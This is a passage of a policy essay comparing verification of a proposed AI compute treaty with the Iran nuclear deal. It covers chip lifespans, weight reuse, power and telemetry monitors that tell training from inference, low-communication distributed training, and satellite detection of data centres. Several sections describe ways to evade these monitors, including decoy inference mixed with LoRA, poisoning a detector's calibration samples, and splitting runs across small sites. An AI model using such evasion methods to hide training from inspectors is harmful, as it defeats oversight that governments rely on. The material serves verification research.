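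Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes such gains as evidence that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. It argues that more efficient algorithms and inference let developers do without the best hardware and let AI run on more kinds of device. Yet it also recommends controls on who may run inference, which queries they may run, and at what scale. Those controls would work where a company runs the model for its customers. But no provider can refuse someone who runs downloaded weights on their own chips, so for models that have already spread, a rising ceiling on chips may still be the best restriction available.

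### Work stored in uranium and in weights

Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 98 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. But a state can use that uranium only once, because it becomes part of the bomb. A state with only enough for one bomb must start the second from natural uranium.

Weights give the same head start every time. Let W be the total work needed for one finished product and S the work already stored in the uranium or the weights. Making n products then takes

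for bombs: nW − S

for models: n(W − S)

If S is 98 percent of W, ten bombs would take 9.02 times the work of making one from scratch. Post-training the same weights into ten different models would take only a fifth of the work of making one model from scratch.

For real models S can be much smaller, since developers devote very different shares of their compute to post-training. An Italian open model described in *EngGPT2* (2026) has the lowest share. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation. The highest shares come from the coding company Cursor, in its *Introducing Composer 1.5* and on the page for that model's successor, *Composer*.

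| Model | Year | Post-training as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | 1.6 percent of chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | More than 9 percent of cost |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | 16 percent of the time from start to finish |
| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | More than 50 percent of compute |
| Composer 2.5 | 2026 | 85 percent of compute, including further training on code |

The shares are measured in different units, and the choice of unit changes the result. EngGPT2's post-training used 1.6 percent of the chip-hours but only 0.6 percent of the operations, because the chips ran at less than a tenth of their nominal speed. The model spends much of post-training generating text, which leaves the chips idle for part of the time. An inspector who assumed normal utilisation would overestimate the operations in such a run.

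Developers already routinely reuse trained models. After releasing Olmo 3, the Allen Institute continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and got an improved model, Olmo 3.1 Think. Based on the durations the institute reports, this took about a tenth of the chip time of the original training. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the downloaded weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot could still sell its own model.

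Composer 2.5 also shows the limits of the head start, because Cursor used almost six times as much compute as had already gone into the Kimi weights. Kimi K2, the model from which K2.5 was made, uses 32 billion weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor's own share must then be at least 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. If the best abilities now require post-training on this scale, old weights are a smaller risk than a stockpile of 60 percent uranium, and a compute limit can still stop someone from building on them. But the finished weights of Composer 2.5 include the results of Cursor's training, and anyone who obtained them could start from there.

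Someone who starts from finished weights also doesn't have to repeat the experiments that led to them, which the training total doesn't include. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a minority of developers' research compute, with much of the rest going to experiments.

### How long the machines last

If chips wore out quickly, a treaty that stopped production would soon reduce the number of working chips. The evidence on their service life is thin. A January 2025 post on the blog Strange Loop Canon gives a lifespan of one to three years for heavily used H100s and an annual failure rate of about 9 percent at Meta. These figures are hard to reconcile, since at a steady 9 percent a year about half the chips would still work after seven years. The lifespan estimate appears to come from a remark by an unnamed Google engineer. The failure rate is extrapolated from 54 days of one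 training run, so it is weak evidence about chips in their fifth year, and some of the faults counted may have been repairable.

Older chip designs remain useful for longer than three years. The developers of EngGPT2 trained it on A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Huang said in April 2026 that current models had largely been trained on the Hopper generation, which dates from 2022.

Centrifuges vary even more in how long they last. Commercial machines in Europe have run for over twenty years, while Iran's IR-1s broke so often that Iran used to replace up to a tenth of them a year, about the rate reported for Meta's chips. The Iran deal's one-for-one replacement rule let Iran maintain its capacity but not increase it, and the same rule would suit chips.

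Chips lose their commercial value well before they fail. *Olmo 3* priced an hour on an H100 at $2 in 2025, and in 2026 SemiAnalysis listed the much faster B200 at $1.73 to $2.60. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. In the AgentPerf test, a megawatt supported 61,400 agents on GB300s and 2,600 on H200s. A company short of power therefore has good reason to sell its old chips, and someone who wants to run a forbidden model can then buy working chips cheaply. If a treaty stopped the production of new chips, the old ones would probably hold their value and their owners would keep them running.

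Computing capacity built before a treaty would therefore remain usable for years after it took effect. The data centre of 1.5 million H100-equivalents mentioned earlier could run about 2.1 million agents at the H200 rate. If 9 percent of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it could still run 1.3 million agents after five years and 800,000 after ten, even with no improvement in software. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want governments to find existing chips and move them to monitored sites, as well as track new ones. If a treaty controlled only new production, the data centre could still run Patel's million hackers for most of a decade.

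## Can civilian use of AI chips be told apart from use a treaty would forbid?

Nearly all uranium goes into reactor fuel or weapons. Inspectors can measure how close a batch is to bomb material by using a mass spectrometer to find the share of uranium-235 in a sample, without relying on what its owner says. They can also use a reactor's output to calculate how much fuel it needs.

A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or some 986,000 megawatt-days a year if it runs 90 percent of the time. If a tonne of fuel enriched to 3.3 percent yields 36,000 megawatt-days before the operator replaces it, the reactor needs about 27 tonnes a year. At roughly 4 SWU per kilogram, enriching that fuel takes 109,000 SWU a year, the figure that Barzashka and Oelrich use. Iran's 5,060 permitted centrifuges could do less than 5 percent of that work.

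The calculation did not settle how much enrichment capacity Iran should have. In July 2014 Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, said that the country would eventually need 190,000 SWU a year and that the other side wanted it to accept 10,000. Khamenei was counting reactors that Iran hoped to build and fuel itself. Its only working power reactor, at Bushehr, ran on Russian fuel. Matching capacity to need also doesn't keep a state away from a bomb, since a plant that can supply one large reactor can also produce material for 20 bombs a year. The deal's limit worked because it was far below the needs of even one reactor, and Iran could accept it because Russia supplied the fuel. But both sides at least used the same unit and argued about reactors that anyone could count.

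### What AI chips are used for

In a single day, the same AI chip can analyze hospital scans, run a chatbot and help train a frontier model. In the interview with Patel, Huang listed fluid dynamics, particle physics and drug discovery among the other uses of Nvidia's chips. Patel replied that the $60 billion Nvidia was making a quarter came from AI, not from pharmaceuticals and quantum physics. That is probably right, but it doesn't help an inspector much, because most AI work is also civilian.

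A chip also keeps no physical trace of its past work, whereas centrifuges leave traces of theirs in the particles they scatter. After a forbidden training run, a chip is physically the same as one that has spent the month processing hospital scans.

Horowitz and Kahn base much of their case in AI Frontiers on AI's wide range of uses. They note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and that even arguments about nuclear power involve fears about weapons. A strict limit on enrichment therefore affects a fairly small industry, with a little over 400 power reactors worldwide. Huang said in April 2026 that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs were in use. Most of these are not the kind used in training clusters, but the market for the larger chips is also enormous. According to Patel, five big cloud companies provided 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

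Huang also said that demand for AI computing exceeded what the whole industry could supply, and he expected the number of AI agents to grow exponentially. A treaty body trying to match a country's computing capacity to its civilian needs would have no equivalent of the reactor calculation. If each person in a country of 100 million got 20 answers of a thousand tokens a day from the 200-billion-weight model described earlier, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per answer, the total would be 8 × 10^23 FLOP a day. About 23,000 H100s could provide that at 40 percent utilisation, which is generous for inference.

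If each person instead had one agent working around the clock, the country would need 1.7 million GB300s at the rate NVIDIA reported in the AgentPerf test, or 71 million H200s at the rate measured there. Neither amount is obviously what the country needs, because people can easily find work for ten times as many agents, whereas a country can't use ten times as much fuel as its reactors burn.

Even the lower figure would be too high for a treaty that relied on capacity limits alone. If the operators switched those 23,000 chips from answering questions to training, they would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 30 hours. A country could keep its capacity small by renting AI from foreign data centres, as Iran bought its reactor fuel, but it would then depend on foreign suppliers for much more of its economy than one power station.

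### The objection from privacy and liberty

One writer on an online forum, who reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, argues that the generality of AI chips makes strict control of them a question of freedom. The writer reasons that electricity is a general-purpose technology but uranium is only one of its inputs, so a government can control uranium closely and leave electricity users alone. AI chips are themselves the general-purpose technology, so a government that controls them as strictly has to look into what people and businesses do with them.

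The writer spent months looking for a technical way to identify dangerous uses while keeping all others private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The writer also warns that whoever ran a strict worldwide system of chip controls would gain great power, and could use it to make authoritarian rule permanent. The writer still supports some export restrictions and rules requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, but asks advocates of stricter measures to weigh these risks against the ones they hope to prevent.

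Huang made a related point when Patel argued that chips enable a kind of weapon. He said the same logic would apply to microprocessors and memory chips, and "you might as well say it to electricity." Patel answered that the United States does restrict exports of the technology for making the most advanced memory chips. So governments already restrict parts of general-purpose technologies, choosing them by how much a particular input matters and how few suppliers it has. Advanced AI chips meet both criteria for now, though electricity would meet neither. But this only shows that a government could control the chips, and the forum writer worries about what happens when it does.

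One reply is Baker's view that dual use is an old problem that nuclear inspectors learned to manage. Nearly all states have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, which is good evidence that states will tolerate inspectors in commercially sensitive places. It does not address the point about electricity, because those inspectors check nuclear material and have no reason to ask how people use the electricity.

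Another reply is that the rules would cover few chips and few users. Sastry and colleagues stress that data-centre AI chips are a small share of all chips, so rules on them would not affect phones, laptops or games consoles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) restricts its proposals further, to anyone using thousands of AI chips for several months. Few organisations do that, and a government could monitor them without monitoring ordinary people.

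A treaty could also monitor data-centre operators rather than their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which cloud companies would add up the chip-hours each customer uses and send a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the United States and China place human auditors inside each other's leading AI companies. They point out that these companies already log experiments and computing jobs, and that most record their employees' screens and keystrokes. The loss of privacy would then fall mainly on a few thousand well-paid employees, who already have little privacy at work.

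These replies are strong as long as the treaty's limits stay high. But a hospital group or a university department could already own more than the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. As that limit fell to keep up with better training methods, inspectors would reach more of the people whom Baker, Kulp and colleagues deliberately left out. The privacy objection is therefore weak at first but gets stronger with time, unless governments also slow research on training methods.

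The objection about power is harder to answer, because a system that monitors only large operators still gives someone authority over them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues accept that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will reject remote off-switches in chips because of the same concern about power. The Iran deal carried less of this risk, because full access to Natanz gave inspectors no control over the rest of Iran's economy.

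### Who decides where the line is?

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that nuclear technology has no clear line between peaceful and dangerous use, though it is sometimes contrasted with AI on this point. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons, she writes, were about where the line lay, and states settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. They chose the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

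The Iran deal fits her account. No physical threshold separates uranium enriched to 3.67 percent from uranium enriched to 4 percent, and Khamenei's figure of 190,000 SWU was a claim about what counts as peaceful. So critics of an AI treaty need a stronger objection than that its limits would be arbitrary. Negotiators could set a training limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same way that the Iran deal's negotiators set 3.67 percent.

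Once negotiators have chosen a limit, compliance is easier to check for uranium than for AI chips. After the Iran nuclear deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, an inspector could test a sample to see whether it exceeded the cap. An inspector checking a running AI chip has to work out what the chip is doing, and most proposals narrow this to whether it is training a model or running one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on that distinction because it would forbid large training runs while keeping today's AI services available.

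### How a verifier might tell training from inference

Training begins with the same computation as inference, then adds the steps that change the weights and, in a large cluster, the exchange of results between chips. An inspector could look for signs of these extra steps or check the operator's account of what the chips did.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the main methods in April 2026. A "near-term" method still needs engineering development but no fundamental research.

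| Method | What the verifier does | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Visits sites and examines equipment | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Measures a site's electricity use | Usable now to find heavy computing, near-term to identify AI |
| Workload classification | Infers the type of work from power, network traffic and chip activity | Usable now with a cooperative operator, near-term with one who cheats |
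| Network limits | Restricts how fast groups of chips can exchange data | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative if built into chips |
| Proof of training | Checks saved copies of the weights by repeating parts of the run | Needs research |
| On-chip metering | Reads a protected count of operations from the chip | Needs research |

The last two would give an inspector the most information. The same source cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years before enough chips have it.

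**Checking the operator's account.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a form of bookkeeping that resembles the IAEA's material balance. The operator keeps a register of everything the chips do. Inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results. They then calculate what is left:

unexplained compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time − verified work

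If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator passes. Larger sites need more exact accounting. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be about 3 percent of the total. At a site with 100,000 H100s over a year, it would be less than 0.1 percent. Even the IAEA's 0.2 percent error at enrichment plants, where inspectors weigh metal cylinders, would be too large to detect that run, and AI inspectors would have to estimate utilisation. An operator could also falsely declare that permitted work ran slowly and use the spare capacity for something else.

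Baker, Kulp and colleagues list further problems. Running the same model twice doesn't always produce exactly the same output, a dishonest operator might write code designed to pass the spot checks, and nobody has yet built the trusted data centres. They outline a plausible solution to each problem, but expect the technical methods to remain open to cheating until research makes substantial progress.

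Inspectors could attach devices that intercept the data passing between chips and look for traffic that doesn't match the declared work. They could also restrict the traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. Text is small enough for the slow link, so the group could still serve users, but it could not exchange the much larger updates that training across many groups requires.

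An advantage of this restriction is that nobody needs to read the text. But 128 H100s can do a good deal of training on their own. At 40 percent utilisation, they would take about 23 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. Training methods that need less communication would also weaken the restriction.

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and trained a program to recognise which runs were training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the program in response. Against the hardest disguises it had not seen before, the program's accuracy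 fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

The readings show how hard the chip is working and nothing about the data, so they partly provide the private method the forum writer was looking for. A cloud company could use the method on its customers today. But the operator's software reports the readings, so an inspector could use the method on the cloud company only with hardware that stops the company from faking them.

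**Measuring power from outside.** An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the weights were updated.

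The researchers also tried four disguises. The best one mixed decoy inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. A program that had not been trained on this disguise caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised detection to at least 98 percent. The four disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

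In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded one chip's supply current only during permitted activity, which was running a model (inference) and sitting idle. A monitor then raised an alarm whenever the current looked like anything else, so it didn't have to be taught what training looks like. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

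This monitor is the closest thing so far to an inspector's measurement of enrichment, and it needs no list of forbidden tricks. But it depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson slipped 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 samples that set the alarm's sensitivity, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training and gave no sign of failure. An inspector who then tested it with undisguised training would have seen it work normally.

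One false alarm every 8.8 hours is an excellent rate for a single chip, but the same rate per chip at a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to combine signals from many chips before they investigated anything.

A meter on the whole building is cheaper and less intrusive. The chips in a large training run all compute and then all exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) and built a program that follows the rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An operator could hide a run in most five-minute stretches by varying the work in each cycle, but over a day the program still caught at least 87 percent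 of such runs. In small-scale tests, hiding this way at best nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result and at worst more than tripled it.

A treaty can work even if hidden training remains possible. If hiding it doubles the cost and still leaves a high chance of discovery, many governments will decide against it. But the building study used simulated power data, and other machines with a regular cycle can cause false alarms. Kimpson's test used a model more than a thousand times smaller than a frontier model. The experiments on real hardware all used Nvidia chips, while a treaty with China would also have to cover Huawei's.

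Better sensors may also bring back the privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from computers to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and have reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts of a model were active. A probe that samples millions of times a second could therefore collect more information than verification requires. Gargiulo and Kulp's own method worked almost as well after they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so a treaty could require slow sensors with little loss in performance.

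### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Most of these tests used training in which the chips process a fixed set of text and repeatedly update the weights. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend most of their time generating the model's attempts at tasks, just as they would generate answers for a user, and they update the weights only after each batch of attempts is scored.

In reinforcement learning, developers generate the model's attempts with the same software that serves customers, and this generation can take most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of roughly 70, 85 and more than 90 percent. Its own tests, with shorter answers, gave 49 and 58 percent. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that a typical cycle for the smaller of two versions of a Cantonese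 model took 462 seconds, including 373 for generation. The main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for the other main training stages combined.

The sensors may still work if the same chips generate the text and update the weights, because the Cantonese model's cycle leaves 89 seconds for everything other than generation, and Kimpson's monitor detected training episodes as short as five seconds. The rhythm of the whole building would be harder to use, since the main cycle lasts nearly eight minutes instead of one second. The update phase may have a faster rhythm of its own, though.

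But developers often divide the work between chips. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster with a small group of machines that update the weights and a larger group that only generates text. A probe on any chip in the larger group would correctly show inference. Kimpson's method would not help either, because the work matches what an honest operator would declare. To find the training, inspectors would have to monitor every chip until they reached the small group, or trace where the generated text went.

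A treaty would have to say whether generating text during reinforcement learning counts as training. If it doesn't, most of the compute in a reinforcement learning run falls outside the limit. If it does, whether a particular piece of text counts depends on what someone does with it afterwards. A company can sell an answer to a customer today and train on it next month. Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, by contrast, stays at that level even if its owner changes plans. An inspector who tried to trace what happened to each answer would be reading customers' conversations, which the defenders of monitoring had promised to avoid.

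One remaining physical difference is that a chatbot's servers can keep the same weights for weeks, while the machines that generate text for reinforcement learning receive new ones after every update or every few updates. A slow network link would make such frequent transfers difficult. At one megabyte per second, which is plenty for text, the 400-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take more than four and a half days to arrive. But a LoRA update a hundredth of that size would take little more than an hour. Gholipour and colleagues also describe systems that let the generating machines work with slightly outdated weights, though this somewhat reduces the quality of the training.

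Inspectors could instead require the chips to keep a secure record of which weights they loaded and when. This would reveal frequent updates without revealing anyone's conversations, but it depends on the protected hardware that is furthest from ready. *Beyond Training* similarly argues that commercial AI services already have many of the tools needed to control inference in general, but that these tools give much weaker coverage of people who run models on their own machines and of operators who don't cooperate.

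A developer who wanted to avoid even the record of weights could have one unchanging model generate millions of attempts, keep the best and train on them later in another building. This is less effective than updating the model continuously. But the chips that generated the text would have done only what a chatbot's servers do, leaving inspectors just the later, much shorter training run to find.

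## Are AI chips and clusters easier to hide or scatter than centrifuges?

Inspectors can put a probe on a chip or a meter on a building only if they know the chip or building exists. Iran kept both of its main enrichment plants secret at first. An exiled opposition group revealed Natanz in 2002, and in 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that they had found Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain. A state that wanted to break an AI treaty might also try to hide a cluster, or split it among so many sites that none attracted attention.

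### How far apart the machines can work

A single centrifuge enriches uranium very little. At the earlier example's gain of a fifth per stage, it would raise the uranium-235 content of natural uranium from 0.71 percent to 0.85 percent. Operators therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade and keep them together in one hall.

An enrichment plant is easier to divide than a cascade, because its cascades can run in separate buildings if someone moves the uranium between them. The Iran deal allowed 5,060 centrifuges in 30 cascades, or about 169 in each. But a single cascade of Iran's oldest machines would take more than 30 years to do the separative work for one bomb. A cascade of its newest machines, each doing 6 to 10 separative work units a year, would take three to five years.

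Until recently, chips in a training run had to stay closer together than that. Developers split each batch of text among groups of chips, and each group has its own copy of the model. Each group calculates changes to the weights, and the groups then average those changes so that all the copies stay identical. In the earlier example of a model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes each, every group has to send about 400 gigabytes after each batch, or about once a second.

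Data centres use special networks to move data between chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe links that carry hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a machine and tens of gigabytes a second between machines. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 53 minutes to send 400 gigabytes, and the chips would sit idle while they waited. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by sending this data over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years.

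### Training with less communication

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. It then works out how far its weights have moved:

change at one site = weights at the start of the round − weights after H steps

The sites exchange these changes and update the shared model. In the simplest version,

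new shared weights = old shared weights − α × average change

where α sets how large a step to take. Every site then starts the next round from the new shared weights. Because the sites communicate once every H steps instead of after each one, the traffic falls by a factor of H.

Compression reduces traffic much further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over the internet with H set to 30. In each block of 4,096 weights, a participant sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. Sending every change at full precision would take 146 times as many bits (2,048 for every 14). Participants kept most of what they left out and added it to the next round. Combined with the 30-fold saving from H, compression reduces traffic about 4,400-fold.

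Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. The previous record holder, Consilience, was a 2025 model with 40 billion weights. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents it mainly as proof that training over the internet works at that size. Consilience performed poorly in Lidin and colleagues' tests, scoring 24 percent on a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 percent, while Covenant-72B scored 67 percent.

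In 2026, Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, an experiment that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises. The same year, Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-weight model on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, whose owners could join or leave at any time. The table compares these runs with INTELLECT-1, a well-known earlier one.

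| Run | Year | Weights | Training compute | Connections | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Internet, up to 14 machines of 8 chips | Chips computing 82 percent of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | Chips computing 94.5 percent of the time |
| Google's test | 2026 | 12 billion | – | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training, with model quality equal to training at one site |
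| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | Hundreds of megabits per second | 63 percent of the efficiency of an H100 cluster |

The company 0G reports using its training framework, DiLoCoX, on a model with 107 billion weights in 2025, but it presents this as a demonstration of the framework, not a finished model.

The 94.5 percent for Covenant-72B looks too high for the stated connection speeds. With the compression settings above, each of the 20 participants would have had to download 19 messages of about 2 gigabytes each. At 500 megabits per second, that takes ten minutes, but Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The connections may have been faster than the stated limit. Each round had 20 minutes of computation, so even with ten-minute downloads the chips would have spent about two-thirds of their time computing.

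Efficiency figures based on time also leave out any loss in what the model learns. Copies of a model that train separately for longer drift further apart, and Lidin and colleagues say that INTELLECT-1's training was less effective because its copies went 100 steps between exchanges instead of 30. Their own model did fairly well against Meta's LLaMA 2 70B, from 2023. It trained on about half as much text, scored higher on two of seven tests and lower on the other five, mostly by a few points.

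These runs are still small. Covenant-72B used about half the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and about a two-hundredth of what the largest runs now use. Going by its published settings, it ran for around 80 days with an average of 17 participants at a time. Doing 10^26 FLOP in the same period would take more than 3,500 such participants. Nobody has shown that the method works with that many, and a secret project on that scale would have thousands of sites and far more people who might reveal it.

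The small size of each participant is more worrying for a treaty. Lidin and colleagues expected each one to have at least eight Nvidia B200s. Eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, which is barely above the 16 that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Larger models do not necessarily make the method less efficient, because doubling a model's weights doubles both the data that participants send and the time they take to compute each step. The whole model does have to fit into each participant's memory, but Avraham and colleagues avoid that requirement by dividing the model into seven stages, so that no participant holds all of it.

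### Why companies are spreading out their clusters

Companies have their own reasons to improve methods for spreading AI computing across sites, including limits on electricity. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions.

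Another is reliability, because in ordinary training one broken chip can stop all the others. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips don't wait for one another. A central program combines the changes from whichever groups have sent them, and a group that broke down catches up later. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a single cluster did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent when the same number of chips was split into sixteen separate groups.

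These companies are connecting very large, easily visible sites with fast private lines. But much of what they learn about training over slow or unreliable connections could also help someone train across many small sites. The Iran deal restricted research on better centrifuges, whereas this research is ordinary commercial engineering, and much of it is public.

Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. It warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may also have to monitor fairly small data centres. The Iran deal combined equipment tracking and site monitoring for uranium enrichment by counting rotor tubes and monitoring Natanz.

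### What gives a site away

Even a carefully run enrichment plant releases tiny particles of uranium. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in individual particles. In 2003, samples from a workshop in Tehran contained enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building before letting inspectors in. Iran then admitted testing centrifuges there. In January 2023, inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Fordow, where Iran had declared a maximum of 60 percent.

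Particles can also mislead inspectors. Most of the highly enriched ones from 2003 turned out to have come from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts. The inspectors also had to be inside the buildings to collect samples. Uranium's radioactivity is even less useful for finding a hidden plant, because it is so weak that detectors at ports and borders can miss it.

Chips don't emit particles or radiation, but they use a lot of electricity. Modern centrifuges use 50 to 60 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so the separative work for one bomb takes about 300 megawatt-hours. Spread over a year, that averages 34 kilowatts, roughly what 30 American homes use. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts, and the 90-day training run in the earlier example would use 21,600 megawatt-hours, about 70 times as much as enriching the uranium for one bomb.

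In electricity use, a big cluster is much closer to a gaseous diffusion plant than to a centrifuge plant. A diffusion plant would need about 12,900 megawatt-hours for one bomb's worth of enrichment. Such plants were enormous and hard to hide, and centrifuges made secret enrichment far more practical because they did the same work in a small building with an ordinary power supply. AI inspectors can currently look for high electricity use, an advantage that nuclear inspectors lost decades ago. They will keep it only as long as dangerous models take that much electricity to train.

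Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment looks out of place. A building of only 2,000 square metres could hold that many chips, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

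The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four missed sites are weak evidence of where the detection limit lies, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

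Epoch AI used company documents, building permits and satellite images to find the facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The other 85 percent aren't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites. It could name the owners of 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners.

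Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a generous upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, because nobody suggests the missing chips are all in one place. If they were, and each was as fast as an H100, they could complete one of today's largest training runs in about three days. A uranium inventory would be useless if its uncertainty were that large compared with the forbidden amount. A treaty based on today's public records would therefore have to start with a thorough search or declarations that inspectors could check.

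### Why finding hidden sites would fail first

Detection gets much harder as sites shrink, because smaller sites look more ordinary and there are more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes, using Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim's 2023 estimates of the number of data centres worldwide.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
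|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Common air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The last column understates the problem, because inspectors would have to search beyond the buildings listed as data centres. In the United States alone, the electricity use of millions of commercial customers could resemble that of a 100-chip site.

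Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s with full confidence, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year, a developer would go from the top row of the table to the bottom in two years, or in a little over four at the threefold rate. A developer who scattered a training run could reach the lower rows sooner, because inspectors would have to find many small sites instead of one big one.

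Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips do not depend on how a site looks from outside. If an owner refuses to cooperate, the authorities can, as a last resort, cut the power to a known site or stop the chip factories, but they have no similar fallback when searching for hidden chips.

Success in one of these tasks makes the others easier. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins, because the hidden stock cannot grow afterwards and will slowly shrink as chips fail.

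### Who can make the machines

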